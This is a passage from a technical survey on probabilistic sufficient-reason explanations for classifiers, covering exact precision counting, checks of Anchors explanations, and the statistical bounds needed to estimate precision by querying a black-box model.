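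If the features depend on one another, the paths still don't overlap, but the probability of a path is no longer a product of per-feature probabilities and has to be computed from the joint distribution. When the features are binary, the probabilistic circuits that Wang and colleagues learn from data can compute it, because a path combined with $x_S$ is a partial input.

### Naive Bayes classifiers

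A naive Bayes classifier with two classes works like a points system. Each feature value adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, depending on how much more common that value is in one class than in the other, and the classifier predicts the positive class if the total is high enough. This classifier has no paths to add up, but many combinations of values give the same total, and the label depends only on the total.

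Izza and colleagues use this to count combinations without listing them. In one of their examples, four features are each worth 1, 2 or 3 points, and the label is positive if the total is at least 8. The program takes the features one at a time and records how many ways there are to reach each running total. After two features, the nine combinations have only five different totals:

| Total after two features | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
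|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ways | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Once all four features have been added, 50 of the 81 combinations reach 8 points. If an explanation fixes two features worth 1 and 3 points, the other two must supply at least 4 more. They do so in 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 of 9 cases, so the precision is 0.67. For a product distribution that isn't uniform, the table would hold probabilities instead of counts.

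Real scores are not whole numbers, so Izza and colleagues round them to three decimal places and scale them up to whole numbers. They report a negligible loss of accuracy. The result is the exact precision of the rounded classifier, which may disagree with the original on a few inputs. Finer rounding requires a bigger table. On the agaricus dataset, a fourth decimal place raised the average time per explanation from 1.3 to 10 seconds in one setting.

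A way of computing precision also gives a way of shortening explanations. Izza and colleagues start from a sufficient reason and use the same one-by-one deletion that finds sufficient reasons, except that a feature can now go whenever the precision stays at or above $\tau$. One of their examples is a classifier that guesses whether a radio listener is young or old from which of five stations the listener likes. For one listener, stations 1, 2 and 5 are a sufficient reason. With $\tau = 0.85$, the procedure runs as follows:

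- Without station 1 the precision is 0.75, so station 1 stays.
- Without station 2 it is 0.875, so station 2 goes.
- Without station 5 as well it is 0.5625, so station 5 stays.

The explanation is therefore {1, 5}. A different order can lead to a different and sometimes longer explanation, so Izza and colleagues try to remove the least important features first. This deletion procedure works for any model whose precision we can compute.

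### Circuits and neural networks

One can write many other classifiers as a logical formula, or circuit, that is true exactly when the label is positive. With yes/no features and a uniform $D$, the precision for a positive label is the number of matching inputs that make the formula true, divided by the number of matching inputs. The second number is easy, since $m$ free features have $2^m$ combinations. Finding the first is called model counting. (In logic a "model" is an assignment of values that makes a formula true, so the term has nothing to do with machine-learning models.)

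The loan formula, Income ∧ (LowDebt ∨ Job), is difficult to count because LowDebt and Job can both be true. Of the four combinations of these two features, two have low debt and two have a job, but adding these counts would include the combination with both twice. Rewriting the bracket as LowDebt ∨ (¬LowDebt ∧ Job) makes the alternatives mutually exclusive, so their counts can be added to give 2 + 1 = 3. Income must be true, which leaves one option, and History can take either value, which leaves two. The formula is therefore true for 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 of the 16 applicants.

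A program can count in a single pass through a circuit, adding at each "or" and multiplying at each "and", if the alternatives of every "or" exclude each other and the parts of every "and" share no features. Decision diagrams, which are like trees whose branches can merge, also allow fast counting. An arbitrary circuit does not allow fast counting, and rewriting it into a form that does can make it enormously larger.

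Izza and colleagues prove that, for types of formula in which it is easy to fix the values of some features, a program can quickly carry out the deletion procedure at every threshold if and only if it can count quickly. The procedure itself shows that fast counting is sufficient. Fast counting is also necessary because the empty explanation qualifies exactly when its precision is at least $\tau$. A program that can check this for every $\tau$ can narrow down the precision of the empty set, which gives the count.

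A neural network must first be translated into a logical formula. This is practical for binarized networks, whose weights and internal signals are all +1 or −1, because each neuron only checks whether a sum of whole numbers reaches a threshold. Even for a small network, the formula is usually too large for an exact count. Researchers therefore use approximate counters, which use random hash functions to divide the solutions into groups so that a logic solver needs to count only a small part of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the true count. This guarantee again has a confidence level, but the randomness comes from the counter rather than from a sample of inputs.

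### How short the explanations get

Izza and colleagues tested decision trees on up to 500 instances per dataset, with all inputs weighted equally. Besides the deletion procedure, they used a logic solver to search for the smallest explanation. The first section gave their results for spam and letters, and these are the averages for the other five trees:

| Dataset | Features on the path of $x$ | Smallest explanation, $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.95$ (precision reached) | $\tau = 0.90$ (precision reached) |
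|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 (98.4%) | 5.6 (94.6%) |
| dermatology | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 (99.7%) | 4.0 (98.8%) |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 (98.1%) | 3.2 (95.4%) |
| soybean | 7.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 (99.8%) | 6.1 (98.1%) |
| texture | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 (99.3%) | 5.4 (98.5%) |

On adult, most of the shortening comes from using an exact sufficient reason, which doesn't involve probability. Reading off the path of $x$ gives 10.7 conditions, and an exact sufficient reason cuts this to 6.8. Allowing exceptions for a tenth of matching inputs removes only about one more.

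The precision reached is well above the threshold in every row because removing a feature lowers precision in steps, and the next step would often go far below $\tau$. A reader who sees only "at least 90%" for the texture tree would underestimate its explanations, which average 98.5% precision. The exact figure is already available, so it makes sense to report it along with the threshold.

On a laptop, the search for the smallest explanation took 0.4 to 18 seconds on average. The deletion procedure took 0.01 seconds or less, and its explanations were at most about 0.2 features longer on average. On every tree, at least 96% of them were subset-minimal.

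Some explanations can remain long even when the average is short. Izza and colleagues also shortened explanations of naive Bayes classifiers, aiming for at most seven features. On their chess dataset, the average fell from 12.1 features to 4.9 at a threshold of 0.90, but only 64% of the explanations had seven features or fewer. Accepting exceptions hardly shortened explanations for a decision diagram that classifies tic-tac-toe boards, which have nine squares. Exact explanations averaged 7.7 squares, and those at 0.90 averaged 7.3.

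In later work, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, applied the deletion procedure to random forests, in which many trees vote on the label. They estimated precision by sampling inputs, with a threshold of 0.95, so these results are not exact. On 17 datasets the average precision was between 0.96 and 0.99, but the savings varied enormously:

| Random forest trained on | Exact sufficient reason | $\tau = 0.95$ |
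|---|---|---|
| ionosphere | 21.5 | 2.9 |
| german (credit risk) | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| agaricus | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| recidivism | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| parity5+5 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

The last dataset is artificial. Its label depends on whether the number of ones among five of its features is odd or even, so leaving any of the five free makes both labels equally likely. No method can therefore find a probabilistic explanation much shorter than an exact one. To check the sampling, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva also compared their procedure with the exact method on eight decision trees. At a threshold of 0.90, the average lengths agreed to within 0.2 features and the average precisions to within one percentage point.

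One experiment used approximate counting for seven binarized networks that each distinguish two handwritten digits, and raised the precision threshold to 0.99. Exact explanations averaged between 19 and 30 pixels, and probabilistic ones between 9 and 13. However, the exact explanations took about half a second each, while the probabilistic ones took between 28 seconds and almost six minutes on average. For the network that distinguishes 0 from 8, 11 of the 100 runs failed to finish in time. The probabilistic explanations took longer because the test for precision 0.99 has to establish how many counterexamples there are, while the test for a sufficient reason can stop at the first one.

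### Do anchors hold up when someone opens the model?

These tools can also check explanations that come from a black-box method. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) checked Anchors explanations of boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. They translated each classifier into logic and produced an anchor for every distinct row in five datasets. For each anchor, they used a solver to look for a counterexample, meaning an input that matches the anchor but gets a different label.

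| Dataset | Rows | Anchors with a counterexample | Average size of anchor | Average size of smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| compas (reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

Some counterexamples are ordinary. In a dataset of zoo animals, a small boosted-tree model labels a pit viper as a reptile. The anchor for this label lists four features, including the absence of hair and milk. A toad in the same dataset has all four, but the model labels it an amphibian. A sufficient reason for the viper's label needs six features, including a tail and the absence of legs.

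This test requires precision 1 over all possible inputs, whereas Anchors is designed only to reach a precision of at least $\tau$ under its own perturbations. An anchor that is right for 999,999 of a million matching inputs fails the test, as does one that is right for half of them. The counterexample may also describe an impossible person, such as an unmarried husband. Ignatiev and colleagues themselves call it "not surprising" that most local explanations fail over the complete input space.

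The reply is correct, so the figures above are not error rates for Anchors. But they do show that an anchor should not be read, as it commonly is, as a guarantee that nothing else about the applicant matters. That reading was wrong 997 times in 1,000 on german but nearly always right on lending, apparently because one or two features determine most of the classifier's predictions there.

What is missing is the share of matching inputs that are exceptions. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, estimated this share for three of the same datasets, although with a different kind of classifier. They trained binarized networks with about 25 neurons per layer, translated them into logic, and ran Anchors on 300 random test inputs per dataset with a threshold of 0.95. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99. They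 then estimated the precision of each anchor with an approximate counter, first over all inputs and then over a neighbourhood of $x$, made up of the matching inputs that differ from $x$ in at most half of the free features:

| Dataset | Average gap from the reported precision, all inputs | Average gap, neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

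On adult, then, the anchors' precision over all inputs averaged roughly 0.65. This is much more serious than the existence of a counterexample, because a threshold of 0.95 allows a few exceptions, but not on a third of the inputs.

The gap still doesn't prove that Anchors estimated its own quantity badly. As in Wang and colleagues' test of Anchors, some of it comes from the change of $D$, because the count gives every combination of values the same weight. The drop from 0.34 to 0.20 on the adult dataset shows how much the choice of $D$ can matter. Even the neighbourhood is less local than it sounds. With ten free features that have five values each, about four fifths of the inputs in it differ from $x$ in exactly five features, because there are many more ways to change five features than one or two.

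The counter also adds uncertainty. Narodytska and colleagues ran it with $\epsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, which guarantees each count only to within a factor of 1.8. Precision is a ratio of two counts, so the guarantee allows it to be off by a factor of 3.24, and a true precision of 0.99 could be estimated as 0.31. They rely instead on an earlier study that found an error of about 0.04 in practice, and their own preliminary tests showed similar accuracy. These results make the gaps believable, but the formal guarantee alone does not establish them.

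Decision trees avoid this second problem because their precision can be computed exactly. They also allow a better test of the first problem. Izza and colleagues ran Anchors on their seven trees, again with a threshold of 0.95, and computed each anchor's precision under the uniform distribution. They ran Anchors once with the original training data and once with uniformly sampled data, so that its perturbations would be closer to the distribution used to compute precision.

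| Dataset | Training data: features | Training data: precision | Uniform data: features | Uniform data: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 7.0 | 76.8% | 10.0 | 93.7% |
| dermatology | 4.8 | 32.9% | 13.1 | 87.2% |
| kr-vs-kp | 7.9 | 69.4% | 3.6 | 97.3% |
| letter | 13.2 | 71.3% | 13.7 | 66.3% |
| soybean | 8.6 | 33.6% | 19.2 | 75.0% |
| spambase | 6.3 | 63.3% | 28.0 | 65.3% |
| texture | 16.5 | 32.2% | 17.5 | 31.6% |

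With uniform data, precision rose sharply on four trees, which suggests that the mismatch between distributions had caused much of their shortfall. On the other three, it barely changed or fell. Only the chess tree, of the seven, exceeded 95%. The anchors were also long. On the letters dataset, they contained more than 13 of the 16 features and still had a precision of about 70%, while the smallest explanations with a guaranteed precision of 95% averaged eight features.

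Izza and colleagues also object that many of the features in an anchor do not appear on the path that $x$ follows through the tree. On the texture dataset, this was true of more than 80% of them. This objection is weaker, because a feature that is not on the path can still belong to a sufficient reason. In the loan tree, the applicant with every feature follows the path "income, low debt", which does not include Job, yet {Income, Job} is a sufficient reason for the approval.

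The low precision is harder to dismiss, but its cause is uncertain. Izza and colleagues warn that the Anchors software can generate samples that don't belong to the distribution of its input data, so even the uniform runs may not have exactly matched the distribution used in the check. That mismatch, or errors in estimating precision from samples, could explain the rest of the shortfall.

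## How is precision estimated by querying the black box?

Someone who can only query the model $f$ has to estimate precision from samples. Suppose they can draw any number of inputs from $D$ that match $x$ on $S$ and submit each one to $f$. Each input gets either the same label as $x$ or a different one, so estimating precision is like estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the model. The problem gets harder when a search algorithm has to find the most precise of thousands of candidate subsets.

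### One feature set, chosen in advance

Let $\hat p$ be the share of $n$ queries that keep the label. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p - \mathrm{prec}(S)| > \epsilon\,\big] \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

We want the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$. Solving for $n$ gives the sample size:

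$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For a tolerance of 0.02 and 95% confidence, this is $3.689/0.0008$, or 4,612 queries. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number to 6,623. Halving the tolerance increases the number more, by a factor of four.

Often nobody needs to know the precision itself, only that it is at least $\tau$. There is a much cheaper test for that: draw $M$ matching inputs and accept $S$ only if all of them keep the label. If the precision were below $\tau$, this would happen with probability less than $\tau^M$, so it is enough to take

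$$M = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln \tau} \right\rceil.$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $M$ is 59, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. If all inputs to the loan model are weighted equally, {Income} has precision 0.75, so it would pass this test about four times in a hundred million.

The drawback is that the test also rejects many sets that deserve to pass:

| True precision | Chance of passing the 59-query test |
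|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 4.8% |
| 0.96 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 55% |
| 0.999 | 94% |

An auditor who expects a few exceptions can use 93 queries and allow one disagreement, which gives the same confidence. But the auditor must choose between the two tests before seeing any answers.

The gap between 59 and 4,612 is partly due to Hoeffding's inequality, which has to work for every possible precision, including 0.5, where the answers vary most. Near 1 they vary much less. A bound based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes advantage of this. For two probabilities $p$ and $q$, the divergence is

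$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

and the lower confidence bound on the precision is the smallest $q \le \hat p$ for which $n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat p, q) \le \ln(1/\delta)$. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) notes that intervals of this kind are tighter than Hoeffding's near the extremes, which is where a good explanation's precision lies.

If all 59 answers agree, the KL bound is $\delta^{1/59} \approx 0.95$, which exactly matches the result of the 59-query test. Hoeffding's one-sided bound is only 0.84 for the same answers. If 97% of the answers agree, establishing a precision of 0.95 takes about 614 queries with the KL bound and 3,745 with Hoeffding's.

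### Choosing among many sets

A search for a short explanation tests many sets, and these bounds don't hold for the set that scores best. Suppose an algorithm applies the 59-query test for a precision of 0.95 to 1,000 candidates, all with a true precision of 0.90. Each candidate passes with probability 0.2%. If the samples are independent, about two candidates will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 86%. Each test is valid on its own, but the algorithm would then report a set that passed by chance as having a precision of at least 0.95, "with 95% confidence".

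The standard correction is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. With $K$ candidates, each one may therefore use only $\delta/K$ of the error probability, and the sample size becomes

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

Estimating precision for 1,000 candidates at the same tolerance and confidence takes 13,246 queries per candidate. With 95% confidence, all 1,000 estimates are then simultaneously within 0.02 of their true values, so the algorithm can use any rule to choose among the candidates. The corresponding no-disagreement test needs 194 queries per candidate, compared with 59 for a single candidate.

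The number of queries needed per candidate grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, $K$. If the candidates are all $2^{50}$ subsets of 50 features, 47,933 queries per candidate are enough. But the total number of queries is the number per candidate times $K$, which is 13 million for 1,000 candidates and infeasible for $2^{50}$.

A repair that needs fewer queries is to search by any method and then draw a fresh sample only for the selected set. The new inputs had no influence on the choice, so the bounds for a single set apply again, and 59 agreeing answers are enough. This certifies the selected set's precision, but it can't show that the search found the best set. If the set fails, anyone who then picks and tests another is again running several tests and must divide $\delta$ among them.

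### How Anchors searches

Giving every candidate the same number of queries is wasteful, because a few dozen are enough to rule out a bad one. Anchors, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, therefore decides where to spend its queries as the answers come in. It works as follows:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one feature of $x$, in every possible way. These extensions are the candidates.
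3. Query the model until it is clear which $B$ candidates have roughly the highest precision, and keep those.
4. Test whether each of the rules kept has a precision of at least $\tau$. Among all the rules that have passed so far, remember the one with the largest coverage.
5. Return to step 2, but discard any candidate whose coverage is no larger than that of the remembered rule. Stop when no candidates are left.

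Discarding candidates in step 5 is safe because adding a feature can never increase coverage. Keeping $B$ rules instead of one makes this a beam search. Ribeiro and colleagues use $B = 10$.

Step 3 is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate is an arm. Pulling it means drawing one matching input and asking the model for its label, and the reward is 1 if the label is the same as for $x$. The goal is to identify the best arm with as few pulls as possible, regardless of the rewards collected along the way.

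Anchors uses the KL-LUCB algorithm from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013), which keeps a KL confidence interval for each candidate's precision. When $B = 1$, the algorithm samples two candidates at each step and updates their intervals. The first is the candidate with the highest estimated precision, and the second is the one with the highest upper bound among the rest. The algorithm stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than $\epsilon$ above the first's lower bound. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan compared this kind of "smart sampling" with "racing" strategies, which sample all the surviving candidates equally and drop the losers, and found strong evidence in favor of smart sampling.

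The intervals have to allow for both the number of candidates and the number of times the algorithm looks at the data. They do this by replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the KL bound with a larger number, $\beta$. Alibi, an open-source explanation library from Seldon, uses

$$\beta = \ln\frac{405.5\,K\,t^{1.1}}{\delta} + \ln\ln\frac{405.5\,K\,t^{1.1}}{\delta}$$

for $K$ candidates at step $t$. With ten candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ starts at 13.7, compared with 3.0 for a single set and a single look.

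If the interval for a rule still contains $\tau$ in step 4, Anchors keeps sampling until either the lower bound rises above $\tau$ and the rule passes, or the upper bound falls below $\tau$ and the rule fails. This can take a long time if the true precision is very close to $\tau$.

### What the search guarantees

For the selection in a single round with $B = 1$, Ribeiro and colleagues state the guarantee as

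$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{prec}(S) \ge \mathrm{prec}(S^*) - \epsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $S$ is the candidate that KL-LUCB picks and $S^*$ is the best candidate in that round. For a wider beam, the same holds for the worst rule kept, compared with the worst of the true best $B$. They set $\epsilon = 0.1$, so a candidate with precision 0.85 may beat one with 0.95 without violating the guarantee.

The comparison covers only the candidates in that round, all of which extend rules that survived the previous round. The final rule is not guaranteed to be the shortest, or to have the largest coverage, among all rules with precision $\tau$. Ribeiro and colleagues pose the maximum-coverage problem but say solving it exactly is intractable.

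The search can miss the shortest rule even if every estimate is perfect. Suppose that another bank approves anyone who has an income and low debt, and also anyone who has a job and a guarantor. Guarantors are common: 80% of applicants have one. The other three features each hold for half of the applicants, and all four are independent. Consider an applicant with an income, low debt and a job but no guarantor. The first two facts are a sufficient reason for the approval. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $B = 1$, the search goes like this:

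| Round | Best candidate | Precision | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {Job} | 0.85 | {Income} 0.70, {LowDebt} 0.70, {no Guarantor} 0.25 |
| 2 | {Job, Income} | 0.90 | {Job, LowDebt} 0.90, {Job, no Guarantor} 0.25 |
| 3 | {Job, Income, LowDebt} | 1 | {Job, Income, no Guarantor} 0.5 |

The search selects {Job} in the first round because most people with a job also have a guarantor. This applicant has no guarantor, so the job contributed nothing to the approval, but the search never removes a feature. It returns a three-feature rule with coverage 0.125, although {Income, LowDebt} has precision 1 and coverage 0.25. A beam of width two would have kept {Income} or {LowDebt} in the first round and found the shorter rule in the second. With more features, a search with a wider beam can also miss a shorter rule.

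### How the confidence is spent

A search with several rounds makes several random selections and tests, and each can go wrong. For an overall confidence of $1-\delta$, the individual error probabilities should add up to at most $\delta$. In Ribeiro and colleagues' published algorithm, every selection and every precision test uses the full $\delta = 0.05$. Over five rounds, the union bound then guarantees with only 75% confidence that all the selections were within tolerance. With ten rules in the beam, there can be 50 precision tests, whose error probabilities add up to 2.5, so the union bound guarantees nothing about them together. The true error rate may be far lower, because the union bound is pessimistic, but the published argument does not establish 95% confidence for the search as a whole.

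Alibi's documentation repeats the confidence statement of Ribeiro and colleagues for the returned anchor, but the code is less strict in several respects:

- **Rounds.** Each round's KL-LUCB selection gets the full $\delta$, as in the original algorithm.
- **Beam.** The precision test divides $\delta$ by $1 + (B-1)d$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten rules and 12 features it divides by 109. With a beam of one, which is the default in the underlying search function, it divides by 1, so there is no correction at all.
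- **Reused samples.** The precision test starts from the samples that selected the rule, so the luck that helped a candidate win also helps it pass.
- **Repeated looks.** If the result is unclear, the code draws another batch and checks again, with the same $\delta$ each time. A bound for a fixed sample size doesn't cover someone who keeps looking until the answer is favourable.
- **Margin.** A rule passes if its estimated precision is at least $\tau$ and its lower bound is above $\tau - 0.05$.

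The margin has the clearest effect. With $\tau = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a beam of one, a rule that keeps the label in 190 of 200 samples passes, although those samples support a precision of only 0.90, even before any allowance for selection. A user who wants the lower bound to be above 0.95 must set the threshold to 1, and then a single disagreement disqualifies a rule. When no rule passes, the code logs a warning and returns the best one that failed.

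Such errors should lower precision by a few percentage points. They can hardly explain the anchors whose precision Izza and colleagues measured at about 32% on the texture tree, since a rule with a true precision of 0.32 will practically never keep the label in 95% of a large sample. A mismatch between distributions, or a failed rule that the software returned anyway, seems a more likely cause. A final test on fresh samples would be enough for the smaller errors, and it would add only 59 queries to the thousands that the search has already made.

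### Words that matter but don't appear

In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) examined whether, when sampling error is negligible, an anchor for a text model contains the features that the model relies on. They used models simple enough that these features are known.

They replaced the beam search with an exhaustive search, which picks the shortest word set with a precision of at least 0.95 and breaks ties by highest precision. They justify studying exact precision by applying Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over all the word sets. The search with estimated precision picks the same set as the search with exact precision if one set is clearly the best, every estimate is within 0.0125 of the true value, and the threshold is set slightly higher. For an 11-word review, the average length in one of their datasets, that accuracy takes about 36,000 queries for each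 of the 2,047 non-empty word sets, or 74 million in total. The exhaustive search is therefore useful for proofs but impractical to run. In their experiments, however, the usual beam search gave very similar results to the exhaustive search with estimated precision.

The default software perturbs a text by replacing each word outside the anchor with a placeholder for an unknown word, independently and with probability one half. Lopardo and colleagues study models that weight each word's count by its rarity, so replacing a word with the placeholder has the same effect as deleting it.

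If the model ignores a word, the exhaustive search never includes it in the anchor, because dropping the word shortens the anchor without changing its precision. This guarantee requires exact precision, but the default software estimates precision from samples. Lopardo and colleagues found that the guarantee fails there, because a useless word can look helpful by chance.

Words that the model does need can also disappear. Consider a model that predicts "positive" exactly when a review contains both "very" and "good", and a review in which "good" occurs once and "very" occurs $m$ times. If the anchor is {good}, the prediction changes only when the perturbation deletes every "very", so

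$$\mathrm{prec}(\{\text{good}\}) = 1 - 2^{-m}.$$

For $m = 4$ this is 0.9375, below the threshold, so the anchor must include both words. For $m = 5$ it is 0.969, and {good} is enough. Adding a fifth "very" to the review therefore removes the word from the explanation, although the model's prediction depends on it as much as before. Lopardo and colleagues ran the default software 100 times on each version, and most anchors omitted "very" once it occurred five times. When a model requires several words, anchors drop the most frequent ones first.

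More queries would not restore "very" to the explanation, because the true precision of {good} is 0.969 under these perturbations. The explanation correctly describes what happens when words are removed at random, and is wrong only if read as a list of the words the model requires.

In another example, the model predicts "positive" if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, the exhaustive search always returns {good}. The set {not, bad} is also a sufficient reason, but a method that looks for the shortest anchor need not report it.

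For linear models, Lopardo and colleagues prove that the exhaustive search, with a close approximation to precision, first picks the words with the largest products of coefficient and rarity weight. It adds them in that order until the precision is high enough, and it never picks a word that counts against the prediction. They compared this with real anchors for logistic models on three sets of reviews, running the default software ten times per document. They measured the overlap between the anchor and the predicted words, meaning the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either:

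| Reviews | All positive predictions | Model's confidence below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | 0.32 | 0.59 |

They treat these figures as confirmation of the theory. That is fair for the uncertain predictions, but an overlap of about a third on two of the datasets is weak. They attribute the low overlap to cases where the model is very confident, so many different anchors reach the threshold and the software returns one of them more or less at random. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) write in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the official implementation is not designed to output the best anchor.

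The pattern was similar for neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, where the network's gradient replaced the coefficients. The overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76 for all positive predictions and between 0.68 and 0.83 for those with confidence below 0.75. So someone who runs Anchors twice on an easy decision may get two different explanations, both with precision above 0.95.

### Spreading the budget over repeated tests

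*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) proposes a method for numerical features that uses both fresh samples and a shared $\delta$. The method looks for a box around $x$, with an allowed interval for each feature, inside which a simple surrogate, such as a linear model like LIME's, agrees with the black box. The share of the box where the two agree is a precision with $D$ uniform over the box. The method lets each feature vary over a range instead of fixing some features and freeing the others.

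The method first finds boxes along one feature at a time and then merges them step by step. At each merge, it collects points where the models agree and points where they don't, and proposes a large box that contains none of the disagreements. Then it draws new points from the box and applies the no-disagreement test. If the test fails, it adds the new disagreements to the old ones and proposes another box.

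Nobody knows beforehand how many tests this will take, so dividing $\delta$ equally is impossible. Havasi and colleagues give the $i$-th test an error probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{i \ln^2(i+1)},$$

scaled so that the sum over infinitely many tests is exactly $\delta$. Failed tests count too. For a precision of 0.99 at 99% confidence, a single test would need 459 agreeing points. Under this schedule the first test needs about 510 and the hundredth about 1,340, so an open-ended search costs less than three times as much per test.

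The method averaged between 13,000 and 245,000 queries per explanation for random forests on five datasets with 4 to 30 features. A baseline that gradually enlarged a small box used between 82,000 and 1.7 million queries across these and two synthetic datasets, and found much smaller boxes. On the 30-feature cancer dataset with a linear surrogate, the typical box volumes (on a logarithmic scale) were $10^{20.9}$ for the method and $10^{6.2}$ for the baseline.

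Because a single disagreement fails the test, the boxes that pass usually have a precision of about 99.99% when only 99% is required, which makes them too small. In a 30-dimensional problem where the best answer is known, the method's boxes had volumes of at most about $10^{24}$, while the largest box with a precision of 0.99 had a volume of $10^{33.6}$. No black-box method can avoid this difficulty entirely. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even getting within a fixed factor of the largest box takes on the order of $\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor}$ queries, where $D$ here is the number of features. This number is 252 for 10 features and 155 million for 30.

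### Fixing the order of the features first

Another way to limit the correction is to consider fewer sets. Afifi (2026), in *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, explains a neural network that plans delivery routes one stop at a time, and asks which customers' data are enough to preserve its next choice. The method ranks the customers by an importance score, then tests the top one, the top two and so on, up to the top 25. The ranking uses the network's gradients, so the method is not purely black-box, but the tests need only queries.

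With at most 25 sets to test, the union bound is cheap. (Dividing $\delta$ equally among a fixed number of tests is known as the Bonferroni correction.) For $\epsilon = \delta = 0.2$, Hoeffding's inequality requires

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln(2 \times 25/0.2)}{2 \times 0.2^2} \right\rceil = 70$$

samples per set, compared with 29 without the correction. The procedure succeeded for 40 of 64 decisions, with an average of 5.0 customers and a median of two. In the other 24, the share of samples that preserved the choice stayed below 0.2 for every set tested. Most of these were near-ties, where a little noise was enough to change the network's choice.

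These guarantees are looser than the word "sufficient" suggests. The procedure accepts a set when more than 80% of the samples preserve the choice, but the estimate may be off by 0.2, so the bound guarantees only that the true share is above 60%, with 80% confidence. This share also differs slightly from precision as defined here, because each sample adds noise to all the data, and the test compares the network's choice on the noisy data with its choice after masking the data of customers outside the set. The procedure returns the first set that passes in one particular order, and Afifi acknowledges that another order may yield a smaller set.

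### Reusing earlier searches

The bounds are expressed in numbers of queries, and queries to a large model are slow. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, report that Anchors took 513 seconds on average to explain one sentiment prediction by Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Anchors spends most of that time sampling, and it starts from the empty rule for each new input, even if it has just explained a very similar one.

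For each input it explains, MAnchors stores the partial rule the search had built when the precision reached about 0.8. For a new input, it finds the most similar stored input and replaces each feature in that input's rule with the closest counterpart in the new one. If the stored rule for one film review was {best}, the starting rule for another might be {nice}. The usual search then adds features until the precision reaches 0.95. If no stored input is similar, MAnchors runs Anchors from the beginning and stores the result.

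For Llama, this cut the average time to 59 seconds, a speed-up of 8.74 times, and used 87% fewer samples. The speed-up was between 1.7 and 2.1 times for random forests, a small neural network, boosted trees and an image classifier. The explanations for Llama grew from 4.3 words to 5.4 on average, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Some growth is expected because a borrowed feature that doesn't quite suit the new input makes the explanation longer without adding much precision.

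Starting from a borrowed rule need not weaken the guarantee, because the rule must still pass a precision test on the new input. However, the experiments used $\delta = 0.6$ for both methods, where Ribeiro and colleagues had used 0.05. By the paper's definition, $\delta = 0.6$ requires only 40% confidence that the precision is at least 0.95. A no-disagreement test at that level needs ten queries, compared with 59 at $\delta = 0.05$.

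## What can be guaranteed from a fixed sample of data?

An auditor can't always generate matching inputs. The reference distribution $D$ may be the real population of loan applicants, which nobody can write down as a formula, and the auditor may have only a table of $n$ past applicants with the model's decision for each. A row is evidence about the precision of $S$ only if it agrees with $x$ on $S$, so even a large table can contain very little evidence about a particular explanation.

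### How many rows match?

If $m$ is the number of matching rows, its expected value is the size of the table times the coverage:

$$\mathbb{E}[m] = n \cdot \Pr_{z \sim D}[z_S = x_S].$$

Suppose the table has 30,000 rows and the features are yes/no, independent and balanced. Each feature in the explanation then halves the number of matching rows, on average. Eight features leave about 117 rows, nine leave 59 and ten leave 29. The no-disagreement test for a precision of 0.95 needs 59 matching inputs at 95% confidence, so nine features is about the limit, and even then roughly half of such tables would have fewer than 59 matching rows. Testing an explanation with 20 features would require a table of about 62 million rows. If $x$ is in the table, the auditor must leave it out, because it agrees with its own label by definition.

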